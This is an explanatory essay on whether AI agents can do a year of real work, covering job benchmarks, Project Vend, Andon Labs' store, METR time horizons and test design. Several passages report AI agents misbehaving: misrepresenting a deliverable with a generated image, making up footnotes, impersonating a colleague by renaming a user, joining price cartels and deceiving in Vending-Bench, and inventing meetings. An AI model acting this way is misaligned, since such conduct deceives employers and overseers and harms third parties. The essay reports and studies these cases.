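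The best agent's automation rate was 2.5 percent when the index came out in 2025. By July 2026, the rate was 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Models released since then might do better.

Some of the increase probably came from better harnesses. Each model had up to 24 hours per project and over 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticized the work until it found nothing more to fix or the budget ran out. Fable 5's budget was $150 per project. If it spent it all on a $200 project, the client would save only a quarter of the price, even if the work was good enough.

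Much of the work still wasn't acceptable. The Center for AI Safety published three of Fable 5's projects as examples and acknowledged that no client would accept any of them as finished. For one of these projects, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was crude and untextured. An employer would consider this worse than poor work, and a judge could easily miss it without opening the 3D file. An automated judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did.

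The gap between parity on GDPval and 15.8 percent on the Remote Labor Index is partly due to the kind of work each requires. GDPval mostly requires documents, which language models are good at producing, whereas the index also requires video, audio and architectural drawings. Neither benchmark tests a whole job. The index excludes projects that require contact with a client or take a long time to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expected progress on both benchmarks to accompany real usefulness. They didn't think even high scores would show that AI could automate a profession from end to end, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained.

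TheAgentCompany, a December 2024 benchmark from a team led by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, simulates a small software company with shared files and a chat system. It has 175 tasks, and language models play the agent's colleagues. In one run, an agent couldn't find the person it was supposed to ask, so it renamed another user with that person's name. The best agent at launch completed about a quarter of the tasks, but that result is too old to show what current models can do. The benchmark resets the company before each task, so an agent never has to deal with the consequences of earlier actions, such as misleading a colleague.

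### Handing over one's own job

The Epoch AI researcher who wrote about the podcast questions also tried to get AI agents to do his own work. He chose three tasks that people at Epoch had done, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, and judged whether he would use the result. This test is much less rigorous than a benchmark, because one person chose and judged the tasks, but it measures what an employer would care about.

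The first task was to rebuild the website for an economic model with over 40 adjustable parameters. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, quickly produced a site that worked and looked good. But many of the site's predictions were far from those of the real model, and it lacked features such as a way to compare settings. Someone who didn't know the economic model could easily have published the site.

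The second was to write a newsletter article about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had all the data, but its draft had no graphs, left out some of the survey questions and explained results with unsupported claims. The researcher gave it about 40 comments over two rounds of feedback. This fixed some problems, but new ones appeared, and he decided it would be easier to start from scratch.

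The third was to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack and to Epoch's website, a dull job that takes him about two hours. Claude, working through a web browser, struggled to copy the text and ended up reading it one screenshot at a time. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, copied the main text but added only some of the footnotes, and made those up. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

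The researcher thought AI had a 10 percent chance of being able to do the website task by the end of 2026, and an even chance by late 2027. For the article, he gave it a 5 percent chance by the end of 2026 and an even chance by around the turn of 2029. For the publishing, he gave it a 10 percent chance by the end of 2026 and an even chance by mid-2028. He had chosen work that he expected to be hard for AI, and newer models have replaced the ones he tried, so his results don't measure how much of his job AI could do today. His forecasts fit Moravec's paradox, since he found the article easier than the website but expects AI to take longer to master it.

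### A simulated year of trading

None of this work lasts long enough to show whether a system can stay on course for a year. Vending-Bench, made by the San Francisco company Andon Labs, tests this by having a model run a simulated vending machine business. In the current version, Vending-Bench 2, the agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* describes the mechanics, from which a typical day goes roughly like this:

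1. The agent reads its email and checks its stock and bank balance.
2. If something is running low, it searches for suppliers, haggles with them by email and places an order.
3. It moves goods that have arrived from storage to the machine and sets their prices.
4. It writes notes or reminders for later and ends the day.
5. The simulator works out the day's sales from the prices, the weather, the season and the day of the week.

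Some suppliers ask absurd prices or switch the goods after agreeing on a deal. Deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. An AI system that fails to pay the daily fee for ten days goes bankrupt. The score is the money in the bank at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

A run involves 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The agent can process only about 69,000 tokens at once, roughly a thousandth of the run. If it agrees on a price with a supplier in March and doesn't write the price down, it will no longer have access to the agreement by summer.

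In the original version, from early 2025, even the best models had some runs that failed. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs, reported that agents misread delivery dates, lost track of orders, or got stuck in loops of increasingly irrelevant messages, and rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to close the business, then tried to report the daily fee to the FBI when it continued to be charged. The failures had no clear connection to when the model's context filled up, so running out of memory probably doesn't explain them.

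Current models are better at staying on course but still run the business poorly. The best result reported by August 2026 was an average final balance of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, according to TechFeed. Epoch AI notes that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, so Opus 5 ended with less than a fifth of what seems possible. However, Andon Labs calculated that figure rather than having people run the simulated business, and an ordinary shopkeeper might make much less.

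An AI system can earn a higher balance and still be a worse employee. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 made less money than earlier models but behaved better. It still joined price cartels, but less often than they did, and some of the earlier models had also used deception to try to raise their balances. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that in a July competition between three models running neighboring machines, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechFeed reported that Sol finished first with about $7,400. The simulation counts money from a cartel toward the balance, but a real manager who fixed prices could get the employer taken to court.

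### A real vending machine

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same kind of business in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first phase of the experiment, called Project Vend, lasted about a month, according to Al-Sibai of Futurism. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and also acted as the wholesaler, without telling the agent.

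Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and, for a time, told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. Customers also repeatedly talked it into discounts. When one pointed out that an employee discount made little sense because nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

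On March 31, Claudius referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded a meeting that never took place, in which security explained everything as an April Fool's joke, and it returned to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode, which a test lasting an afternoon would probably not have revealed.

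Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius got a customer database, a web browser and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. One of the most useful changes was a procedure requiring it to research the price and delivery time before making an offer. Customers paid more and waited longer, but the quoted prices and delivery times were realistic. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

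Adding a second agent to manage Claudius as chief executive helped less. It cut discounts by about 80 percent, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, whereas a human manager is useful partly because they make different mistakes from the clerk.

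Some of the remaining mistakes could have been serious in a larger business. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It also announced that a staff member had been elected chief executive, and the organizers had to take back control. Wall Street Journal reporters, who had their own machine, manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

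The agents still needed a lot of human help in the second phase, but not all of it should count against them. People stacked the shelves for them, which a human manager could also delegate. People also had to get Claudius out of bad deals with customers, and that should count because a competent shopkeeper would have avoided most of those deals.

### A shop with human employees

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco store run by Luna, an agent built on Claude models. Luna got $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to open a store and make a profit, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). It chose the goods, advertised for staff and held about 20 job interviews by video call with the camera off. It hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs with guaranteed pay, Fortune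 (2026) reported.

The AI agent Luna's run is probably the closest trial so far to the year-long-job test. After five months, Luna had taken in about $20,000 and had a little over $60,000 left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The AI itself had cost about $20,000. Luna's pricing is unlikely to have helped, since it charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

The store may have lost more than the missing $40,000, because Andon Labs presumably paid some of its costs separately. If the revenue went back into the same account, the store spent about $60,000 in all. Rent of $7,500 a month and the AI bill would account for nearly all of that, leaving almost nothing for two full-time salaries and the stock.

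The best-documented decision concerns an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy when the store opened but later lost track of it, and for months it responded kindly to each late arrival. The staff at Andon Labs then prompted it to search its memory for policies and consider whether the employee was a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and the staff reviewed the decision and carried it out. However, according to LobsterBlog, relaying a report by TIME, Luna first recommended a formal warning and changed its answer only after a manager made clear that dismissal was the desired outcome.

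Petersson said that a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. Luna had lost track of the policy, so its patience didn't come from weighing the employee's circumstances against the policy. The same thing happened in July, when an employee who had expected to be half an hour late opened the store 91 minutes late. News Anyway reported that Luna logged this as no issue.

Luna also had more help than a store manager normally gets. NBC News reported that Andon Labs set up Luna's bank and email accounts and continued to approve significant purchases. Those are reasonable controls, and many human managers work under similar ones. But etailment reported that Andon Labs also had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law unless the workers paid attention to it. A competent manager would not need that much supervision.

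The store's losses are harder to interpret. New shops often lose money in their first months, and no human manager has run a similar store on the same budget for comparison. It's also unclear how much the store is meant to succeed as a business. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes it as having no clear purpose except as marketing for Andon Labs. Luna's handling of the attendance policy is better evidence of its ability as a manager than the losses are, because a competent manager would have remembered the policy whether or not the shop was a good idea.

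Andon Labs also has an agent running a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave an enthusiastic account of the café's busy first two weeks, but two weeks is little evidence of how an agent would do over a year. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Google's Gemini lost $6,000 running the café before a GPT model replaced it.

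The table compares how long the work lasted in each trial, what people contributed, and what the trial left out of a job.

| Trial | Length of the work | What people did | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | About seven hours of an expert's time per task | Wrote the request and supplied the files | Finding out what needs doing, and dealing with the consequences |
| Remote Labor Index | Median of 11.5 hours of a freelancer's time | Wrote the full brief | Contact with clients and long-term results |
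| TheAgentCompany | Separate office tasks | Designed the office and its simulated staff | Anything carried over from earlier tasks |
| Epoch AI's trial | Three tasks | Chose the tasks and gave comments on one | The rest of the researcher's job |
| Vending-Bench 2 | A simulated year | Nothing during the run | Real customers, colleagues and legal consequences |
| Project Vend | A month, then a longer second phase | Stocked shelves, approved purchases and undid bad deals | A human shopkeeper for comparison |
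| Andon Market | Five months so far in the published accounts | Served customers, approved large purchases and corrected legal mistakes | A human manager for comparison |

### Whether an employee has to learn

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks models can't yet replace employees mainly because they don't learn on the job. In a June 2025 essay, *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, he argued that people are valuable at work mostly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practice. A new employee may be nearly useless for months and very good after a year. A language model doesn't improve in this way because using it doesn't change the internal numbers set by training, so it starts each new session with the abilities it had on its first day.

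An employer can rewrite the model's instructions after each mistake, but Patel doubted that this was an adequate substitute. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away when she makes a mistake, and writing instructions for the next student, who has also never played. No student will learn to play well from reading the instructions, however good they become.

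One reply is that a system can keep notes, as human clerks do, and that models can take in more and more text at once. After the first phase with Claudius, Anthropic likewise expected better tools and better use of long contexts to fix many of Claudius's problems. Patel had considered this reply. He agreed that models can become quite useful during a single session, but thought a written summary would lose too much of what they had picked up, except perhaps in software engineering, where most of the work is already text.

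GDPval and the Remote Labor Index can't settle whether Patel is right, because each task starts afresh, with nothing to learn from the last one. Epoch's newsletter article gives Patel some support. Even forty written comments didn't get Claude's draft to a standard the researcher would use. He suspected this was partly because Claude knew too little about his preferences as a writer, which a human assistant would have learned over months of working with him.

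Project Vend supports both sides. Claudius went back to offering discounts days after agreeing to stop, although it had a tool for taking notes. In the second phase, a written procedure largely stopped it from quoting prices without research, and Anthropic compared such procedures to institutional memory. But people had noticed the mistake and written the procedure, so the organization had learned more than the agent had. It would be expensive to employ someone who needed that help with every mistake.

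Another weakness of written memory is that an AI system may not look up a note when it is relevant. When an employee messaged about a late bus, Luna didn't look for its attendance policy, and it applied the policy only after the staff prompted it to search. A longer context would help if it kept the policy in view all year. Andon Labs could also program the harness to display the policy whenever someone was late, but that would fix only this problem. Someone would still have to anticipate which rule mattered in which situation, and knowing that without a reminder is much of what people mean by experience.

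Written memory does have one advantage in a year-long job, because the model may be replaced partway through. By July, Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, which hadn't come out when the store opened. A new model can read the old one's notes, but anything the old one learned by changing its weights might be lost.

The improvement in Project Vend doesn't show whether Claudius learned anything by itself, because the models, tools and instructions all changed along the way. A better trial would keep these fixed and compare how often the agent repeated old mistakes in its first and sixth months. If the rate fell, that would suggest the agent had learned from its notes in a way Patel thinks it can't.

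## Can a year of work be judged without waiting a year?

An AI model given a year-long job may be superseded within months. Suppose a firm had hired Claude Opus 4.5 as its accounts clerk at the start of December 2025. Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, as Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and Anthropic has since released at least four more Opus models. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in under three months. In *AI #196*, a newsletter from late November, Zvi listed GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini Neon as models he had not yet covered properly.

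The testers could keep the clerk on Opus 4.5 all year, but few firms would still choose that model by December 2026, when the result came in. They could instead upgrade the clerk with each release, as Andon Labs did with its store manager Luna, though the result would then apply to a series of models. An employer might accept that, but anyone who wants to know whether a particular system is AGI would not, and would like at least part of the answer sooner.

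### Comparing a system with experts on a time limit

Richard Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, proposed replacing the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a scale. A system is a *t*-AGI if it outperforms most experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have only time *t* for each task. A one-minute AGI would have to beat them at answering questions about a short text, and a one-hour AGI at diagnosing patients or writing short articles. A one-month AGI would have to beat them at things like founding a startup or supervising a large project. A one-year AGI would have to beat them at basically everything, because Ngo thinks people can almost always split longer projects into parts. He thought the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs.

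The time limit applies only to the human experts. A system that does in a week what they do in a year has still beaten them, so in principle a one-year AGI could pass the test quickly.

Ngo expected long tasks to be especially hard for AI. Staying coherent over time is difficult even for people, and a long task takes a model further from the situations in its training. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and real time, which limits how much data developers can gather.

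Readers questioned whether a task's length is the right measure. One had spent a month or two working out how a new kind of lidar would behave, after which he could answer questions about it almost instantly. He thought the important ability was the one he had used in those months to build up a set of new concepts. Ngo replied that the task to compare was the month of research, not the questions at the end. But the reader pointed out that summarizing a 10,000-page book also takes a person a month and is probably far easier for an AI. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, though he expected this to happen closer together than people might otherwise think. Another reader objected that some learning, such as becoming a surgeon, takes longer than a year, so a system might do every existing job and still be unable to learn a new profession.

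Testing for a one-year AGI also requires results from many experts who have each spent a year on a task. Collecting these results would take as long as the year-long-job test, but testers would only have to do it once and could perhaps use old projects with good time records.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has turned a similar idea into a measurement. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure, which has four main steps:

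1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it mostly uses experts' estimates.
2. It runs the AI agent six times on each task and, after checking for cheating, records how often the agent succeeds.
3. It fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the chance of success from the time a person needs.
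4. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The point where it crosses 80 percent gives the 80% horizon.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

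In March 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but Cotra, who works there, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at around 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the limit of its ability, and it was running out of them. Of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those.

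On November 20, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did much worse when the work required judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

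### From 16 hours to 2,000

A full-time work year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times 16 hours, so a 16-hour horizon has to double about seven times to reach it (2^7 = 128). The table shows how long this would take at three doubling times: 89 days (METR's January estimate for the trend since 2024), four months (Newsroom America's figure), and seven months (METR's original paper). It also includes two other starting points, an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Mythos Preview and a 40-hour work week for Astra.

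| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | At 89 days | At 4 months | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (Mythos Preview, 50% success) | 7.0 | 20 months | 28 months | 49 months |
| 4 hours (Mythos Preview, 80% success) | 9.0 | 26 months | 36 months | 63 months |
| 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra, about a work week) | 5.6 | 17 months | 23 months | 40 months |

Counting from May 2026, the first row gives dates between January 2028 and June 2030.

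Errors in the starting point matter less than a change in the doubling time. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the human times might reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30 percent, though it couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60 percent. A 30 percent cut is half a doubling, which would add two months if horizons double every four months. A return to doubling every seven months would add 21 months. *METR Time Horizons* included such a slowdown by the end of 2026 among its scenarios, but the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports suggests it hasn't happened. Forecasts based on the slower rate have tended to be too low. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and by early March she thought it much too conservative.

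The kind of work makes a larger difference. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reported that horizons were fairly similar for math and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen, as an accounts clerk often does. At four months per doubling, that gap would delay a horizon of one work year by about two more years. In the same note, METR also estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. In some kinds of work, length may not predict success at all. OpenAI found that the price of freelance software jobs, which ought to reflect the hours they take, didn't correlate with how often a model succeeded at them.

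Horizons are also much shorter for work inside the AI companies than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents succeeded at 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that AI reached 80 percent success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

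Some of this gap is expected, because METR times people who are new to the project and suggests thinking of a two-hour task as what a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project might need only a tenth of the time, which would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained. If the gap stayed the same, it would only delay the date when AI can do a year of work. Naam argues that the gap is growing, in which case the doubling times in the table are too short for real work.

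### A year's task is not a year in a job

A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long a model works on it. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so a model with a 2,000-hour horizon might finish a year's worth of work in days or weeks. The testers would learn that the model could do something very difficult, but not how it would respond in October if a supplier disputed an agreement made in March.

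Most of a clerk's year is a series of separate short tasks rather than one long one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them at once. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Most invoices are unrelated, so in that respect the job is easier than a 2,000-hour task. But the job also includes things that METR's tasks mostly leave out. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work: a program must be able to score each task, none involves other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or penalize mistakes. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) adds that workplace goals may change during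 a project and that people may disagree afterward about whether the work was good.

### If every hour carries the same risk

Extrapolating the 50% horizon also sets a low standard, as Marcus complained in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. Few employers would want a clerk with an even chance of success. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple way to estimate success rates at other lengths. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, and that any failure ruins the task. If its chance of getting through one hour is *q*, its chance of getting through two is *q* × *q*, and so on. With a 50% horizon of *h* hours, its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is then

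2^(−*t*/*h*).

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with *h* as the half-life. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete a 32-hour task 25 percent of the time and a 40-hour task about 18 percent. Its chance of completing a 2,000-hour task would be 2^(−125), or about one in 4 × 10^37.

Rearranging the formula gives the horizon needed for any success rate *p* as *h* = *t* / log₂(1/*p*). A 90 percent chance of completing a 2,000-hour task requires a horizon of 2,000 / 0.152, or about 13,200 hours, which is more than six years of full-time work. Getting there from 16 hours takes 9.7 doublings, instead of 7 for a 50 percent chance, which adds about 11 months at one doubling every four months.

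METR's results can be used to check the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. If the risk of failure were constant, its 80% horizon would be 289 × 0.322, or 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. Opus 4.5 therefore failed at short tasks much more often than its results on long ones would suggest.

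Noise may explain part of the difference between the predicted and measured 80% horizons. According to METR's March note, uncertainty about the human times pushes 80% horizons down and the best models' 50% horizons up. METR's central corrections lower the prediction to about 65 minutes and raise the measured value to about 32 minutes. Corrections at the far ends of its ranges eliminate the difference. Mythos Preview fits better even without corrections. Based on its 16-hour 50% horizon, the predicted 80% horizon is about 5 hours, and the measured value was about 4 hours.

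OpenAI's research tasks provide a second check. If the risk of failure is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. A success rate of 46 percent on two-to-four-hour tasks should therefore fall to about 21 percent on four-to-eight-hour tasks, but OpenAI reported 35 percent. For March, the same calculation gives 5 percent, and the reported rate was 13 percent. Success again falls more slowly with length than the constant-risk model predicts, although researchers may give agents different kinds of work when the task is long, so length may not be the only difference.

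Ord could still be right about individual tasks. GPT-5's results show that tasks that take people about the same time can be easy or nearly impossible for a model. As tasks get longer, the model starts failing the hard ones first, while the easy ones keep the average success rate up, so the overall curve is flatter than the curve for any one task.

The predicted chance of completing a 2,000-hour task depends heavily on the shape of the curve. METR fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length, so the chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *k* sets the steepness. The two measurements for Opus 4.5 imply a *k* of about 0.58. With that value and a 16-hour horizon, the chance of completing a 2,000-hour task is about 6 percent. Ord's formula and METR's both give 50 percent at 16 hours, but at 2,000 hours Ord's prediction is lower by a factor of more than 10^36. Neither prediction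 is very reliable, because METR's longest tasks are far shorter than 2,000 hours.

### What recovery from errors changes

People usually get through a year of work by noticing and fixing most of their mistakes, rather than by avoiding them. Suppose an agent makes one mistake every ten hours, or 200 in a work year. If it catches and fixes 90 percent, an average of 20 remain, and its chance of a year with no lasting mistakes is about two in a billion. If it catches 99 percent, an average of two remain, and the chance rises to 14 percent. To have a 90 percent chance, it can miss only about one mistake in 1,900. Halving the share of mistakes the agent misses lengthens its horizon as much as halving the number it makes.

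Recovery is possible only if the mistake is discovered and someone can undo it. A clerk who pays a bill twice can ask for the money back, but can't unsend a confidential letter. Some mistakes also make later ones more likely. In the first version of the vending-machine simulation Vending-Bench, agents that lost track of their orders rarely recovered, so their risk of failure rose as the run went on. A clerk's risk would fall as they learned which suppliers to watch. Short tests therefore make a system look better than it is if its risk rises over time, and worse if its risk falls.

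Holding a job for a year also doesn't require a flawless year. A human clerk who made one lasting mistake a month would have almost no chance of a flawless year, but plenty of firms would keep that clerk. So even if Ord's model were exactly right, 2^(−125) would not be a system's chance of holding a job for a year.

### Simulated time, probation and replayed records

Testers can simulate a year instead of extrapolating, as Vending-Bench does. *Improving AGI Evaluation* (Hawkins, 2025) proposes a similar test for office administration. The system receives documents by email and processes them according to a job manual, but in a few cases the rules conflict, and it has to ask for more information or refer the case to a manager. In the easiest version, the instructions list the rules that may conflict and the steps to take if they do, while in the hardest, the only instruction is to follow the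 manual.

Such a simulator could take a clerk through a change of software, a dishonest supplier and the year-end accounts in an afternoon. But it contains only the surprises its designers thought of, and if language models play the suppliers, they may be easier to deal with than real ones. A human baseline is also harder to get, because a person can't work through a year's correspondence in an afternoon.

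Testers could use probation, as employers do. They could require a good week, then a good month, then a good quarter, and stop as soon as the system failed. This would catch some serious problems early. For example, within about a month of starting work, Anthropic's shop agent Claudius promised to deliver products while wearing a blazer, though it had no body.

A successful probation is weaker evidence than a failed one. A system that makes 12 serious mistakes a year on average still has a 5 percent chance of making none in three months. To rule out an average of more than one a year with the same confidence, testers would need three years of work without a serious mistake. If the system is software, they can get those three years of work in three months by putting 12 copies in 12 offices. If the offices close their accounts at different times of year, a few of the copies will also go through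 a year-end.

If twelve copies each work only the first quarter, none of them reaches a ninth month, so the calculation works only if the risk of failure stays the same over time. The testers could partly get around this by giving some copies the files and notes from nine months of an earlier clerk's work. That would show whether a system can use a long history, but not whether it would have kept good notes itself.

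The remaining shortcut is to replay a year that has already happened. Hawkins recommends out-of-time testing, a forecasting method in which developers build a model with data from before a certain date and test it on later data. His example is the paper that introduced Bitcoin, which combined earlier research and needed no experiments. Testers would give the paper's references to a system trained only on material from before the paper, and see whether it could produce something equivalent. He reports no results from such a test.

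For an accounts job, testers could take a firm's emails, invoices and bank records dated after the model's training data ends and release them to the system in order. They could then compare its decisions with those of the clerk who did the job, and they would already know which invoices had turned out to be fraudulent. But the records contain replies only to what the clerk wrote. If the system questions a bill that the clerk paid, the records won't contain the supplier's answer. The testers can have the system continue from what the clerk did after each decision, but then its mistakes can't build up. Or they can have another model play the supplier, but then the rest of the replay is a simulation.

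Testing a model on a full year of records from after its training also means waiting until at least a year after its training data ends, and by then newer models have replaced it. Private records avoid most of this problem, because a model is unlikely to have memorized correspondence that a firm never released. But the firm would have to be willing to give the testers a year of that correspondence.

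## What has to be fixed in advance for the test to be fair?

Whether testers use a real office, a simulator or a replayed year, they have to choose the tasks, the robot or employer, the preparation, the tools and the budget. Any of these choices can decide whether a system passes. If testers make them after seeing how the system performs, they can get almost any result they want, perhaps without meaning to.

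### Who chooses the tasks

If organizers publish the tasks, developers will train on them. Hiding the exact questions helps less than one might expect. In competitions based on the original ARC-AGI puzzles, according to *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), entrants pursued the highest possible score instead of AGI. They generated artificial training data to improve skills useful only for those puzzles, and some submitted hundreds of entries to learn what worked on the hidden set. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

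Developers can also spoil a task by accident. Xu and Ren (2022), in *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI*, call this "the trap of developers' experience". Someone who debugs a system on a problem learns how to solve that problem, and some of that knowledge ends up in the system. Suppose a robot dog misses a glove because it never looks under desks. Its developers will probably add an instruction to look there. That will make the next glove easier to find, but it won't show whether the system can think of other places to look, such as behind a radiator, without being told.

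Secret tasks avoid this problem, and Andrew Ng's multi-day test relies on them by letting a judge design the tasks. But two judges may set tasks of very different difficulty, so their results would be hard to compare. Outsiders also have to trust that the judge didn't choose tasks to suit a conclusion.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the method for choosing tasks and a few examples, but keep the actual test tasks secret until the test is over. ARC-AGI-3, the current version of the puzzles, has 25 demonstration games that anyone can play and a separate set for official scores. For the robot-dog test, the organizers could ask people in an office building to write down every errand they run for a month, then pick 30 at random. If the organizers deposited the list with a notary before the test, nobody could swap a task later. Publishing the list afterward would let others check it, but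 the organizers would then need new errands for the next round. To compare rounds, they could have the same people, or the same older AI system, attempt both sets.

The organizers would also have to decide how often to include unusual errands. If most errands in the building involve carrying a parcel down a corridor, a random draw will select mostly those, and a system could do well without handling anything unexpected. The organizers could reserve a third of the places for errands that came up only once in the month, but they should announce that rule before the draw.

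The choice of tasks also limits what a pass can show. As Anthropic acknowledged, Project Fetch left out the harder low-level parts of robot control, so even a perfect result would not have shown skill at them.

### Which robot and which employer

Epoch AI's review of robot abilities judged robots' ability at each task by the robot that did it best, whether that was a humanoid, an arm or a machine on wheels. That makes sense for finding out what robots can do, but a test of one general system needs a different rule, because the best dishwashing robot and the best delivery robot may be unrelated machines, each built for its own job.

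Organizers could name one robot dog in advance, which would make the test easy to repeat. But developers would then have months to practice with it, and a promise not to do so is hard to check. Choosing the robot at random from several models on the day would make such practice less useful, but it would also make the trial more expensive, and a system might fail because it was given the robot with the worst camera.

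Employers differ more than robots do. A firm that belongs to the AI developer, or wants publicity from the trial, has a reason to overlook mistakes. A firm can also redesign the job without telling anyone, for example by sending every disputed invoice to another clerk. One safeguard is to use a job that a person held until the test began and to keep that person's job description.

### How much preparation

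The bad online advice in Project Fetch suggests that a test without documentation may partly measure luck in finding the right web page. Wang and colleagues dealt with this in their simulated robot tasks by writing instructions that state every convention an agent couldn't infer. They also removed the original benchmarks' expert policies and demonstration data so that an agent couldn't copy a known solution.

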